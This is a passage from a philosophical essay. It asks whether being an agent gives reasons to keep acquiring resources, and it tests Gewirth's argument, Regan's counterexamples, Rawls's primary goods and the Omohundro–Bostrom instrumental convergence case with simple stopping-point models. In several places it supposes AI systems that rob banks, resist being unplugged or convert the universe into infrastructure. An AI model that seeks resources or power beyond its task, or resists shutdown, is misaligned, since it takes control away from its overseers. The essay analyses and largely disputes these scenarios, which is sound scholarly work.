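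These accounts differ in practice over additive goods. Bauhn's agent has a good reason to value improvement even when her present projects do not call for it. A carpenter who is happy in her trade at thirty may want to do something else at fifty, and savings or a second skill would then help. In Beyleveld's account, she can accept that she will be less able at fifty, and the argument then does not require her to value the savings or the second skill.

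Bauhn's account seems to describe sensible people better than it describes agents in general. The Internet Encyclopedia's article on Gewirth, which Bauhn also wrote, lists prudence among the additive goods. If some agents lack prudence and would gain by acquiring it, one cannot assume it in a proof about every agent. Bauhn could reply that nobody can act without some ability to learn from experience, and that anyone with this ability can foresee that her purposes will change. But a person can foresee that she will want to travel at seventy and still not care whether she will be able to.

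Moving so far from the agent's actual purposes also creates a problem. Regan prefers Gewirth's approach to the political philosopher John Rawls's because Gewirth starts with someone who has a particular purpose. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* starts with people who do not know what they value but want to be able to pursue it, whatever it is, and Regan finds the concerns of such people irrelevant. Bauhn's generic agent still has her own projects, but much of her reason to gather general means comes from purposes she does not yet have. To that extent, Regan's objection to Rawls also applies to Bauhn's agent.

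Prudence can supply a motive. David Enoch has asked why anyone should care about meeting the standards of agency unless she has some independent reason to be an agent. Beyleveld replies that this question presupposes that reasons get their force from desires, and that it is incoherent to attribute motives to oneself while implying that one is not an agent. This reply may show that the agent is inconsistent without giving her anything she wants. Bauhn's prudent agent, however, wants a life that goes well, and this desire moves her to look after her abilities.

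Even so, prudence is a poor basis for always seeking more. As Bauhn describes it, the prudent person asks which of her possible ends are most worth pursuing, given her capacities and deepest aspirations. She partly fits her ends to her abilities, instead of enlarging her abilities to fit every possible end. She may also keep a reserve against the unexpected. An agent that expected to exist for thousands of years, and had little idea what it would come to want, might prudently keep a far larger reserve. But an argument for unbounded acquisition would have to show that no reserve could be large enough.

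### Making the best of oneself

The most demanding language in Gewirth's work comes from his last published book, *Self-Fulfillment* (1998), which is about the good life. He distinguishes aspiration-fulfilment, in which a person satisfies her deepest desires, from capacity-fulfilment, in which she makes the best of herself. Making the best of herself means putting her freedom and well-being to the "most effective" use she can, as far as morality allows, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

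Gewirth's superlatives "best" and "most effective" describe how a person uses her freedom and well-being. She can use what she has better without having more of it, so the superlatives don't require a person with more capacity to keep acquiring more. According to the encyclopedia, "most effective" doesn't simply mean achieving as many goals as possible. A person is supposed to reflect on her abilities and preferences, choose some major goals, such as a career or a cause, and try to meet their standards of excellence. Gewirth's examples include an electrician, an athlete and a philosopher.

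He does expect people to grow. They need prudence, courage and temperance, and education and art can widen their understanding of what is worth doing. Most of these are improvements in the person, which she cannot stockpile like money or processors. Some projects also require external resources. A cellist may not be able to make the best of herself on a bad cello, so she has reason to find a better one, but no similar reason to want forty.

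Capacity-fulfilment can even restrain acquisition. If someone's deepest desire is to become as rich as possible, satisfying it would be aspiration-fulfilment. For capacity-fulfilment, Gewirth would have her ask whether she *should* want this for herself, given what she can do and what she owes to others. Her answer may also change as she ages. After retirement, making the best of herself may mean learning something new, but Gewirth also says she must accept herself for what she is, and he contrasts ageing gracefully with a neurotic longing for youth. Since capacity-fulfilment involves accepting some decline in one's powers, it cannot require those powers to increase for ever.

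The ideal is not part of Stage I either. A carpenter who does adequate work, goes home at five and never learns bookkeeping may be failing to make the best of herself, but she is not contradicting the claim that she is an agent.

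## Testing the commitment on agents with narrow or temporary purposes

The carpenter has customers, children and plans for next year, so almost any general ability will be of some use to her. But Kramer (1999) points out in *Reason Without Reasons* that Gewirth's argument works only if it applies to agents' purposes "regardless of what those purposes are", so it must also hold for agents with much simpler lives. If even one coherent agent need not value some good, other agents' reason to want it must come from what they happen to want.

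### Zeke, Joan and the value of being alive

Regan invents a man called Zeke, whose only purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing the rituals Baal has commanded. Regan doubts that Zeke must even value being alive, although Zeke can't perform rituals if he is dead. He borrows a distinction from *The Makropulos Case*, the philosopher Bernard Williams's essay on whether death is a harm. Some projects are unconditional: we want to stay alive to carry them out. A parent may want to live long enough to give her children a good start. Other projects are conditional: we care about them only for as long as we happen to be alive. Someone might hope to eat at every three-star restaurant in France without wanting to live a day longer to do it.

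Zeke's worship could be conditional. Perhaps Baal commands only that people worship him while they live, or Zeke expects to join Baal in paradise. In either case, Zeke has no reason to prolong his life to perform more rituals. He might obey a command not to kill himself and still not care whether he dies. Regan finds nothing in the idea of agency that guarantees an agent more than one final purpose, or any unconditional purpose. He grants that every human being wants to avoid severe pain, but dying is also a way to avoid it.

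Joan, another of Regan's agents, wants to be dead. She has to value some of her abilities, and she needs other people not to stop her. Regan agrees with Gewirth about this, and mentions people who want to die, cannot physically end their own lives and are denied help. Joan must be alive to act towards her goal, but she need not value being alive as a means to it, because the goal could come about without her acting. If she died in her sleep tonight, she would have what she wanted. However, if she wants, for its own sake, to end her life by her own act, she must stay alive until she can do so.

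The principle of instrumental reason in *Williams' False Dilemma* covers whatever is necessary to "pursue or achieve" an end. The two verbs usually pick out the same things, because an end such as a finished kitchen is usually achieved only if someone pursues it. In Joan's case they pick out different things, and only "achieve" gives the right answer about what she must value.

Zeke and Joan are counterexamples to the claim that every agent must value its own life. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, considers someone who can escape a threat to his life only by taking a certain step. Gewirth thinks this person must accept that he ought to take it, unless he is not "even minimally rational or conatively normal" ("conative" means to do with wanting and striving). Zeke seems rational enough, since he does everything his purpose requires. If normal striving includes wanting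 to go on living, the argument applies to normal agents but not to Zeke. Gewirth is also discussing a prudent agent here, and Zeke need not be prudent.

Beyleveld's exit clause handles both cases better, and he even allows that an agent's only purpose may be to end its life. Zeke and Joan can therefore accept his conclusion without contradiction, but it gives them no reason to survive. Likewise, Omohundro's chess-playing robot has reason to resist being unplugged only if it wants to stay on in order to play, not if it just wants to play well whenever it is on.

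### Valuing only what the purpose requires

Regan's main objection is that an agent need value only the freedoms its actual purposes require. Zeke needs the law to permit the worship of Baal, but he does not need it to permit the worship of a rival god, Marduk. Many legal systems have allowed one religion and banned others. Regan uses the name "additional freedoms" for the claim that Zeke must also want the worship of Marduk to be permitted. He finds no explicit argument for this claim in *Reason and Morality*, because Gewirth thinks of freedom as general from the start. Regan therefore looks for an argument that Gewirth could have used.

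Suppose we tell Zeke that if he worshipped Marduk, he would want the freedom to do so. Zeke agrees. He adds that he would be wrong to want it, because worshipping Marduk is an abomination. Gewirth's reasoning implies that Zeke has contradicted himself. Regan thinks he has not, and that the appearance of a contradiction comes from confusing two propositions:

- Whatever an agent's purposes are, the agent regards those purposes as good.
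- Every agent regards as good whatever purposes it might have.

The two propositions differ in where "whatever" appears. The first is that, for every purpose *p*, if an agent has *p*, then the agent judges *p* to be good. The second is that the agent judges this to be true: for every purpose *p*, if I had *p*, then *p* would be good. An observer can accept the first as a fact about agents, but the second attributes a very strange belief to each of them. Voters generally think the party they vote for is the best one, but it doesn't follow that a Green voter thinks the Conservatives would be the best party if she voted for them.

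Regan accepts that agents regard their purposes as good, whatever those purposes are, but denies that an agent must believe its purposes would be good whatever their content. Gewirth writes that an agent regards the fulfilment of his purposes as good "regardless of their specific contents", which could mean either. But Zeke values his purpose *because* of its specific content. An agent who valued its purposes whatever their content would in effect think them good because they were its own.

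Gewirth could reply that Zeke may not appeal to his preference for Baal, because it does not follow from the concept of action. Regan answers that Zeke never accepted this restriction, which Gewirth adopted himself. Gewirth's argument has to show that Zeke contradicts himself, and Zeke can ignore the restriction without doing so.

This confusion matters mainly for goods that serve many purposes but not Zeke's, such as a second language or a degree in accounting. If every possible purpose requires a thing, then his does too, and he must value it whether or not he cares about any other purpose.

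Gewirth also says that an agent's well-being as an agent consists more of its general abilities than of its particular purposes. This might give even Zeke a reason to increase his abilities. Regan replies with the example of a woman who wants to be a great dancer. She has good reason to give up smoking if it harms her dancing. But if she ought to give it up because it reduces her ability to pursue purposes she hasn't yet thought of, then she ought to give up dancing too, since years of training will prevent her from developing many other abilities. That is absurd, because people often achieve what they care about most by letting other abilities go. The example therefore counts against any general requirement to keep one's abilities as broad as possible.

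### General capacities, changes of mind and insurance

Gewirth and Beyleveld treat freedom as one general capacity, so they can reply that Zeke's ability to choose Baal is the same ability he would use to choose Marduk. If so, he cannot have one without the other, even if he never notices that they are the same.

Regan asks what this single ability could be. If it consists of Zeke's settled dispositions, it includes a disposition to worship Baal, which does not help him worship Marduk. If it is only the fact that Zeke does what he is disposed to do when nothing prevents him, that fact is nearly true by definition, and it is unclear what he would be valuing. Regan does not consider this argument conclusive, and it seems to leave out some possibilities. Self-control, for instance, would help a worshipper of either god, and nobody has it by definition, since some people have much more of it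 than others.

Regan has another argument that does not depend on what the ability is. To worship Marduk freely, Zeke must not be compelled to worship Baal. But if Baal cares only about bodily movements, Zeke might welcome the compulsion. He would even be content to have Baal's priests move his body through electrodes in his brain. He would then no longer be choosing, and so no longer be an agent, but Regan sees no reason why Zeke must mind.

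In *Williams' False Dilemma*, which answers Williams rather than Regan, Beyleveld separates the power to choose from freedom of action, the ability to do what one has chosen. He says that the power to choose is part of being an agent rather than a means to the agent's purposes, so it is not a generic condition, whereas freedom of action is. This avoids the puzzle about what the inner ability consists of, but it makes the rest of the dispute harder for Beyleveld, because freedom of action depends partly on laws, which can permit one god and ban another.

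Beyleveld also argues that nobody can be the particular agent she is without being an agent, so Zeke cannot escape a requirement on agents by saying that he is only a worshipper of Baal. This is right, but Zeke can accept that he is bound by whatever agency requires and still deny that it requires him to value the freedom to worship Marduk.

Another reply is that Zeke may change his mind. Gewirth describes people as "prospective" agents, and quotes Thomas Hobbes's remark that a man wants "to assure forever the way of his future desire". Taken literally, the remark could justify a great deal of stockpiling. Regan accepts that every agent must care about the near future, because actions take time. But what an agent needs in the future depends on what it wants to achieve now. Zeke may regard converting to Marduk as a disaster, and may want a compulsion to worship Baal because it would prevent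 him from converting.

Bostrom's list of convergent means creates the same difficulty for the change-of-mind reply. If an agent has reason to keep its final goals, it has little reason to save resources for the goals it would have if it failed to keep them. It might still need those resources for its present goals, but then the possibility of new goals adds nothing to the case for saving.

Finally, unused capacities may be worth having as insurance. Regan finds this plausible in many cases, though he thinks the reason is weaker than the reason to value what one needs now. Insurance can also create a risk. If reliable priests are controlling Zeke's movements, the freedom to choose would mean that his own weakness of will could interfere with his worship. He can reasonably want to have that freedom if the priests ever stop, without wanting it in the meantime.

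Even an agent with one purpose can have reason to want many things as insurance. Regan describes an activist whose only aim is to stop the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze. She has reason to want abilities that might help her oppose it, and Regan grants that she will "want a great deal", but she has no reason to want the freedom to build the dam or to campaign for it. Her purpose limits the kinds of ability she has reason to want, but the example sets no limit on the amount of money she could use.

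### Agents who are not fanatics

When Regan presented these arguments at a conference, many listeners thought they depended too much on zealots. He replies that he used extreme cases only to make the point clear. His more ordinary agent, Zelda, also worships Baal, but she admits that she may be wrong and wants to be free to follow Marduk or Ishtar one day. However, she thinks only a lunatic could worship Dagon, and she has no wish to protect her ability to do so. Many ordinary people also regard some ways of life as unfit for anyone, though they don't all reject the same ones.

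Regan points out that knowing a belief might be false is different from giving it up, so Zelda can admit that she is fallible without having to want the ability to act on whatever she comes to believe. She will also be fallible in the future. If she ever comes to favour Dagon, she will either have discovered a truth or made a mistake, and she can reasonably think now that a mistake is more likely.

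Regan nevertheless accepts that most people must value much more than Zeke does, because they have many projects and expect to have new ones. He also thinks an agent should value the freedom to pursue anything that is good for the same reasons her own projects are. If a pianist cannot explain why playing the piano is valuable without implying that the violin, poetry and botany are valuable too, she should want people to be free to pursue them as well. But she need not want anyone to be free to play video games if she thinks they are a waste of time. Gewirth's argument requires the agent to want freedom for any future project, which Regan says we could only assume, not prove. Bauhn's prudent agent, who wants to succeed in whatever she may later take up, is close to the agent Regan says we would have to assume.

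Zelda is a better example of an agent who need not value general freedom than of one who need not value general resources. She has reason to value money even though it could also pay for a temple to Dagon. But a recovering gambler may hand her wages to her sister each month because she knows she might gamble them away. She has plenty of uses for money and is still better off, by her own standards, with less of it to hand. Most people are not in her position, so Regan's critics are right that we have to rely mainly on agents like Zeke to show that an agent need not value extra resources.

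### Basic, nonsubtractive and additive goods after the test

The case for basic goods holds up best. An agent trying to do something by its own action needs to be able to act until it has finished, however narrow its purpose. If Zeke intends to perform a ritual himself tomorrow, he needs to be alive and well enough to do it. That need lasts only as long as he has a purpose that gives him reason to stay alive. If all his purposes are conditional, his agency gives him no reason to pursue a longer life.

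Zeke has to protect his nonsubtractive goods only where losing them would affect his worship. He should look after his knees if the ritual involves kneeling, but he need not mind forgetting his Spanish. Regan suggests that Zeke might not even object to paying taxes that support Marduk, as long as he can continue his own rituals. The taxes would reduce his wealth without making him less able to worship, which is all he wants to do.

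If Regan is right, additive goods are the first goods that arguments from agency fail to support. Someone can act perfectly well for a purpose without having any use for greater ability. If Baal asks for a short prayer that Zeke already knows by heart, neither education nor a higher income will help Zeke. They would help if Baal wanted a marble temple, but then Zeke's reason to want them would come from that particular request. Likewise, a program with a temporary purpose, such as planning tonight's deliveries before shutting down for good, has no use for processors that arrive tomorrow.

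If Gewirth and Beyleveld are right that capacities are general, Zeke must value more than this, because any ability he needs to serve Baal could also be used to serve other gods. But the argument only gives him a reason to value the ability he already needs, described more broadly. If he must be able to read a prayer book, he must value being able to read, which would also let him read a cookery book. This gives him no reason to read faster or to learn another alphabet.

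The argument helps even less with resources, because the number of purposes a resource can serve doesn't determine how much of it an agent can use. A retired man with a dozen cheap hobbies may need only a small pension, which he can spend on any of them. Bostrom's pi machine has only one purpose, narrower than Zeke's, but could use every computer on Earth.

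## Asking how much is enough

The retired man needs some money, because he can't fish without a rod. He might also be better off with more, since he would catch more fish with a better rod. Neither point supports the further claim that he would have reason to keep getting money however much he had.

Let V(r) measure how well an agent's purposes go when it has r units of a resource, and let k(r) measure, on the same scale, what the agent gives up or risks to get the next unit, including its time. An agent needs some of the resource if V is very low when r is zero. It is better off with more if V(r + 1) is greater than V(r). It never has reason to stop if V(r + 1) − V(r) is greater than k(r) for every r. A diabetic needs insulin but could die of a double dose, so needing a thing doesn't imply being better off with more of it. An agent that is better off with more can still have reason to stop,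 because each further gain may be smaller than k(r).

### Rawls's people, who prefer more to less

Rawls defended a version of the second claim in 1971. In his theory, people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them their place in society, their talents and their values. So that they can still look after their interests, Rawls gives them a list of "primary goods", which a rational person is supposed to want whatever else she wants. The social primary goods are rights, liberties, opportunities, powers, income, wealth and a sense of one's own worth. He assumed that everyone would prefer more of these to less, because people with more can generally count on greater success in whatever they intend to do.

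Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, lists primary goods among several earlier, hopeful uses of an idea that Bostrom later applied to machines. On Sharadin's reading, the people Rawls describes have reason to secure a minimally acceptable share of primary goods when they choose political arrangements, whereas the machines Bostrom describes have reason to acquire "extreme levels" of physical resources.

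Rawls knew that some people, for religious or other reasons, might turn out not to want more, but he replied that nobody has to accept more than she wants. A person who may turn out to be either a nun or a shipowner should therefore ask for the larger share, since the nun can refuse it. This reasoning is sensible for a gift that can be refused without loss. It doesn't show that the nun has any reason to work for the larger share, or how much the shipowner should give up for a second ship.

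Adina Schwartz objected in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973) that Rawls's assumption would help produce a society based on a preference for more wealth over less. Someone who emerged from behind the veil and found she was a socialist could not accept such a society. Rawls's reply doesn't help her much, because even if she refused a pay rise, she would still have to live among people who compete for them.

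Thomas Nagel argued in the same year that the idea of primary goods favours individualistic plans of life over plans that depend on people's relations with one another. Suppose a woman wants to live in a village that owns its fishing boats in common. If everyone's private income rises, hers included, her neighbours may buy boats of their own, and the life she wanted will be harder to find. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, replied that critics who accuse liberalism of this bias have misinterpreted it, though he thought they had raised important questions about society and culture. Whether or not Schwartz and Nagel refuted Rawls's theory of justice, their examples show that a person can have a coherent plan of life that more wealth would not advance.

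In Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, Anthony de Jasay writes that if a rational person wants to fulfil her plan of life, "it seems meaningless to wish to more-than-fulfil it". He adds that Rawls cannot treat the plan as all or nothing, because Rawls describes it as a mosaic. Partly fulfilling a plan is better than not fulfilling it at all, so more resources can keep helping for a long time, but only until the plan is fulfilled.

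Rawls did not think that accumulation should continue forever. He argued that justice requires each generation to save for the next only until just institutions are secure. Average income at that point might not be very high, and he thought that great wealth beyond it was more likely to hinder people than to help them. This is consistent with his assumption that people prefer more, because that assumption is about choosing between larger and smaller shares, while saving requires people to give something up.

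Rawls later changed his account of primary goods. In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999), he calls the original account a serious weakness. It had left unclear whether primary goods depend only on human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person, and he decided that they depend on the ideal. He redefined them as what people need, rather than prefer, as free and equal citizens who cooperate with others over a complete life. The emphasis thus moves from people wanting more of these goods to citizens needing some of them. A delivery-planning program is not a citizen, so the revised account doesn't help determine how many processors it has reason to want.

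### Omohundro's and Bostrom's case for more

Omohundro and Bostrom are in much the same position as Rawls's people, because they have to say what would be useful to a machine without knowing what it will want. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) says that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources can usually produce better outcomes. He infers that a system will try to get more resources if it maximises expected utility, which is the average value it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood.

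His example is again the chess robot, which has reason to rob banks because money would buy it chess books and tutors. It would also prefer to get resources early, because it could use them for longer and stop others from using them. Since most resources are in space, the robot has reason to explore space and get to each region first.

The argument depends largely on the robot's goal. This version of the robot gets its reward from winning "as many games of chess as possible" against good players, so there is always another game to win. If it only had to win one match, it would need some computing power and perhaps a few books, but robbing a bank to prepare would be risky.

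Bostrom observes that people usually seek far more than their biological needs require, for comfort but also for status, mates, friends and influence. He considers it "entirely unwarranted", for two reasons, to infer from this that a superintelligent machine with no social rivals would be satisfied with enough computing power to run its mind, along with some virtual reality.

One argument for unbounded resource acquisition is that resources can be turned into almost anything. With mature technology, a machine could use matter and energy to run faster or for longer, to create simulated civilisations, or to build backups and defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. This assumes that matter and energy can advance the machine's goal, and that the goal is not yet fully achieved. A cook can turn flour into bread, pasta or cake, but she doesn't need more flour if everyone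 has eaten.

The other reason is that technology makes resources easier to get. Bostrom's example is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds. Once a machine had launched one successful probe, the copies could gradually colonise much of the observable universe with no further effort from the machine. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the new resources had only slight value, and Bostrom thinks it might continue indefinitely despite "steeply declining returns".

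This second reason assumes that the machine cares about the distant future. In Gallow's example, a superintelligent agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would be irrational, even with more advanced rocketry, because it would delay the milk.

A machine might also care about the future but give it less weight than the present. Bostrom argues in a footnote that ordinary discounting would not eventually bring expansion to an end. The cost of sending a probe in 100 million years and the resources it would bring back are both worth almost nothing today, because discounting shrinks them together. He allows for a constant factor between the two, but that factor can determine whether launching is worthwhile at all. Suppose each probe costs 1 unit and brings back 2 units ten years later. If the machine discounts the future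 at 5 per cent a year, the return is worth about 1.23 when the probe leaves, so launching is worthwhile now and will still be worthwhile in a million years. At 10 per cent, the return is worth about 0.77, and launching is never worthwhile. The footnote therefore shows only that steady discounting gives a machine no reason to begin expanding and later stop, while whether it has reason to begin depends on how heavily it discounts the future.

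Bostrom suggests that even a machine that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter, both to defend the planet and to build computers that work out better ways of using it. This makes sense if the machine wants the planet arranged as well as possible, because there may always be a slightly better arrangement. If it wants only to keep the planet's oceans below a certain temperature, it has much less to compute.

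Bostrom's conclusion about unlimited acquisition applies to a superintelligent "singleton", a machine so powerful that it faces no significant opposition. He grants that agents that can't easily get or use resources may often find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort, and that an agent that starts late may find everything taken. Even the singleton would eventually have to stop, because the expansion of the universe would carry the remaining matter out of reach, but it might still have reason to want more.

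These arguments are informal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call them "primarily philosophical" in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, and researchers later tried to make them exact with theorems about power-seeking. Sharadin restates Bostrom's argument in two premises: an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, and acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal. The conclusion is that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources.

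Sharadin doubts the second premise, but even if it is true, the conclusion is weaker than it looks. Suppose a man who needs one blanket acquires ten thousand. This promotes his goal of keeping warm, because he is warmer than he would be with none, but the first blanket or two provide nearly all the warmth. To find out whether an agent has reason to acquire an extreme amount, we have to compare that amount with slightly less and ask what each further unit adds.

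### How many computers to rent

Suppose a program has one night to find a fault in a water company's records and can rent computers to help. With r computers, its chance of finding the fault is 1 − e^(−r/10). Finding the fault is worth 100, in the same units as cost, and nothing else about the night matters to the program.

The first computer is worth about 9.5, because it raises the chance of success from zero to about 9.5 per cent. Each later computer is worth less, because more of its search repeats what others have already done. The twenty-third is worth about 1.05 and the twenty-fourth about 0.95, so if each computer costs 1, the program should rent twenty-three, which gives it a 90 per cent chance of success.

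In general, when the program has r computers, an extra one is worth about 10e^(−r/10). The program should stop acquiring computers when this value falls to c, the cost of a computer, so the best number is 10 ln(10/c), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Cost per computer | Best number | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | about 23 | 90% |
| 0.1 | about 46 | 99% |
| 0.01 | about 69 | 99.9% |
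| 0 | none: more is always better | approaches 100% |

Each tenfold drop in cost gives the program reason to rent about 23 more computers. If the cost fell a millionfold, from 1 to 0.000001, the best number would rise only from 23 to about 161. Making success a million times more valuable would have the same effect. So even an agent that cares enormously about a task and can buy help for almost nothing can have reason to stop at a fairly modest number.

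If extra computers cost exactly nothing, the program always has a reason to rent another, because even the two-hundredth slightly raises the chance of success. This is true only because the chance of success in the formula never quite reaches certainty. Bostrom relies on the same feature when he argues that even a machine with a finite task could go on acquiring resources to check its work. If forty computers were enough to search every record perfectly, the program would have no reason either to rent a free forty-first or to refuse it.

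The program stopped at twenty-three computers when its goal was to find one fault. If its goal is instead to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, and each computer produces digits worth 2, there is no number at which it should stop. Each computer still costs 1, so every additional one brings a net gain of 1.

The pi program would have a stopping point, even though its task is endless, if each additional computer cost more than the last. Suppose it acquires the nearest and cheapest computers first, so that when it has r computers, the next costs 1 + r/100. Once it has a hundred, the next costs 2, and the program would only break even by acquiring it.

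### Two ways to have no stopping point

In these examples, the program never has reason to stop adding computers if each further one always brings more than it costs. This can happen because the gain from each computer stays large enough, as it does for the pi program while the price stays at 1. It can also happen because each further computer still helps a little and costs nothing, as in the search for the fault with free computers.

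A goal can benefit from more resources at every level without justifying unlimited acquisition. The search for the fault benefits in this way, as do some tasks that have no end. Suppose an archivist's collection of r letters is worth 100 ln(1 + r), so that every letter adds value and the total has no upper limit. If each letter costs her 1, she should still stop at 99, because the hundredth adds slightly less than 1.

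Costs that fall without reaching zero can also leave an agent with no stopping point, as Bostrom's probes illustrate. In the search for the fault, the gain from an extra computer halves roughly every seven computers. Suppose the cost of an extra computer starts at 1 and halves equally fast. The gain then stays at ten times the cost, so the program never has reason to stop, although its total cost can never exceed about 10. But if the cost halves only every fourteen computers, the gain falls below it at about forty-six computers, and the program should stop there. Bostrom's conclusion about steeply declining returns therefore requires the cost of expansion to fall at least as steeply as the returns, not just to be low.

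Being an agent does not guarantee that either the gains from acquiring more resources persist or the costs disappear. Agency requires a purpose, but the purpose can be to finish a kitchen, say a prayer or deliver some milk, none of which can be improved endlessly. Omohundro adds that a rational agent maximises expected utility, but that does not provide the guarantee either, because the program that stopped at twenty-three computers maximised expected utility by stopping.

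A defender of unbounded acquisition might reply that agents rarely have only one purpose, but an agent can carry out many tasks without a growing stock of resources, because many resources can be reused. The carpenter fits her hundredth kitchen with roughly the same tools as her tenth, and replaces only what wears out or goes into the work. A machine that lasted for thousands of years might have millions of tasks, but a long series of tasks calls for a steady supply of materials, which can be large in total without increasing from one task to the next. The carpenter would need a growing stock if each kitchen had to be bigger than the last, or if she wanted to fit as many as possible, but that need would come from what she wants.

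Even an agent has to use time and effort to acquire resources. In his account of efficiency, Omohundro argues that a system should divide its resources among its parts so that a little more would do equal good in each. By his own reasoning, then, a system should put less into acquisition whenever the effort would do more good elsewhere.

How much acquisition would cost a superintelligent machine depends partly on what the machine wants, so we can't simply reply that it would cost almost nothing. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the costs are low is already assuming something about the machine's desires. If a machine could want anything, as Bostrom holds, it might want to leave the Moon untouched, and mining the Moon would then have a high cost for it however good its machinery was. The objection doesn't defeat the reply entirely, because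 some costs depend mainly on technology. A better engine uses less fuel whatever its owner wants, and a machine that cared only about calculating pi would have few other uses for the fuel. But we can say that expansion would cost that machine little only because we have been told what it cares about.

If an agent could always acquire resources without giving anything up, it would also have less reason to stockpile them. Someone who lives beside a clean spring need not store water, because she can fetch more whenever she is thirsty. She should store some if the spring may dry up or if her neighbour is about to fence off the spring. Omohundro's argument for acquiring resources early concerns cases like the fence, where resources are easy to get now but others may take them later. The agent's reason to hurry then depends on having rivals and expecting to need the resources.

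A capacity can also use resources after an agent has acquired it. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then has little need to process complex information, and digests part of its own brain.

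## Asking whether keeping a capacity requires enlarging it

The sea squirt gives up a capacity it has little further use for. An agent that still needs its capacity may have reason to acquire more than it will ever use, to avoid losing what it has. Stage I gives agents a much clearer reason to defend their capacity than to increase it. But if the only way to defend it were to keep increasing it, Gewirth's argument would support unbounded acquisition.

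### Power after power

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that everyone has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only when they die. Some people hope for greater pleasures, and some can't be content with moderate power. But Hobbes thought that even a content person will want more, because he cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well "without the acquisition of more". This is why kings, who have the most power, still work to secure it.

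Hobbes defines a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", which is close to what Beyleveld calls a general capacity for successful action. Power includes strength and prudence as well as riches, reputation and friends. In Gewirth's terms, Hobbes treats additive goods as means to nonsubtractive ones.

The carpenter's van is a nonsubtractive good. To be surer of having a van next year, she might save for repairs, rent a locked garage or buy a second van. The savings, garage and second van are additive goods, since she doesn't have them yet and they would make her more able to succeed, but her reason to get them is that she might lose the van she has. If she can't keep it without a garage, the principle of instrumental reason requires her to rent one or accept that she may lose the van. So even when we classify her goods correctly, a reason to keep what she has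 can also be a reason to get more.

Because the baseline moves, whatever she acquires becomes something else to protect. The total she needs can still be finite. Suppose a program has ten servers, and backups and security for each one take a tenth of another server's time. The program needs one more server to protect the ten, a tenth of a server to protect that one, and so on, for a total of about 11.1. In general, if protecting each server takes a further g servers, the program needs 10/(1 − g) servers when g is less than 1. When g is 1 or more, no finite number is enough. Hobbes's argument therefore leads to unbounded growth only if protecting a gain takes at least as many resources as the gain itself.

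### Never being certain of success

Hobbes's worry is about losing what one has. Bostrom argues that an agent could also seek more resources because it is unsure whether it has achieved its goal. In a footnote to his 2012 paper, he imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and to correct any mistake. It could then keep repeating these checks.

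Bostrom develops the point in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, where he uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for cases in which a machine turns much of the reachable universe into equipment for a harmless-looking goal. He argues that asking for a fixed number of paperclips, such as a million, instead of as many as possible does not solve the problem. A machine that reasons well about evidence "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed, because its senses and memory could be wrong (quoted in John Danaher's commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies). It should therefore keep making paperclips after the millionth, and Bostrom imagines it building a huge computer to look for obscure ways in which it might have failed.

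If this is right, few goals are safely finite. Even Gallow's milk-fetching agent might spend centuries after delivering the milk checking that it had succeeded. A deadline helps, because if the goal is to deliver the milk by ten o'clock, nothing the agent does after that can change whether it succeeded.

The simplest reply that doesn't depend on rewriting the goal is that each check is worth less than the one before. Suppose the 32 paperclips are worth 100 to the machine, there is one chance in a thousand that something is wrong with them, and each check finds and corrects nine-tenths of the mistakes that remain. The first check is worth 0.09, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. If each check uses resources worth 0.001 to the machine, it should stop after two. Bostrom accepts this. In a footnote, he claims only that the machine could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant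 cost" and if no other action had a higher expected utility.

Risk can also give the machine a reason to stop checking, even if resources are free. Building a bigger computer might start a fire or alarm people who could interfere. If each new check carries a one-in-a-million risk of losing the paperclips for good, the expected loss is 0.0001 per check. The third check is still worthwhile, but the fourth isn't, because it is worth only 0.00009. And an agent with other goals has to take time from them to check, however plentiful matter and energy are. As Thorstad points out, agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others to pursue one.

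Extra checks may also fail to reduce the doubt that prompts them. A machine that suspects its camera is faulty learns little by taking more pictures with it. It could use a different camera, but if it doubts its own reasoning, it must still use that reasoning to interpret every result. Some doubt may therefore remain whatever the machine acquires, and doubt that no resource can reduce is not a reason to acquire more.

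Finally, an agent might be content with a high enough probability of achieving its goal. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean aiming for an acceptable result instead of the best possible one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) argues that satisficing is more than a low-effort approximation to finding the best option, because the agent behaves differently once it has reached the acceptable range. A satisficing machine that was 95 per cent sure of its paperclips could stop without making a mistake by its own standards.

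Danaher reports that Bostrom considers this too, and replies that the machine might not reach 95 per cent in a way that people would find natural. It might pick an enormous project that happens to meet the target. That is a serious problem for someone designing the machine. But the reply shows only that the machine might have no reason to reject the enormous project, not that it would have a reason to choose it. On this account, the machine has no further use for resources once it has reached its target.

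Designers could give an agent reasons to prefer modest plans. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, mentions aversion to risk, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. Any of these would make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive. Agents with such preferences are still agents, so agency doesn't require the endless checking that these preferences discourage.

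### Spares for ten servers

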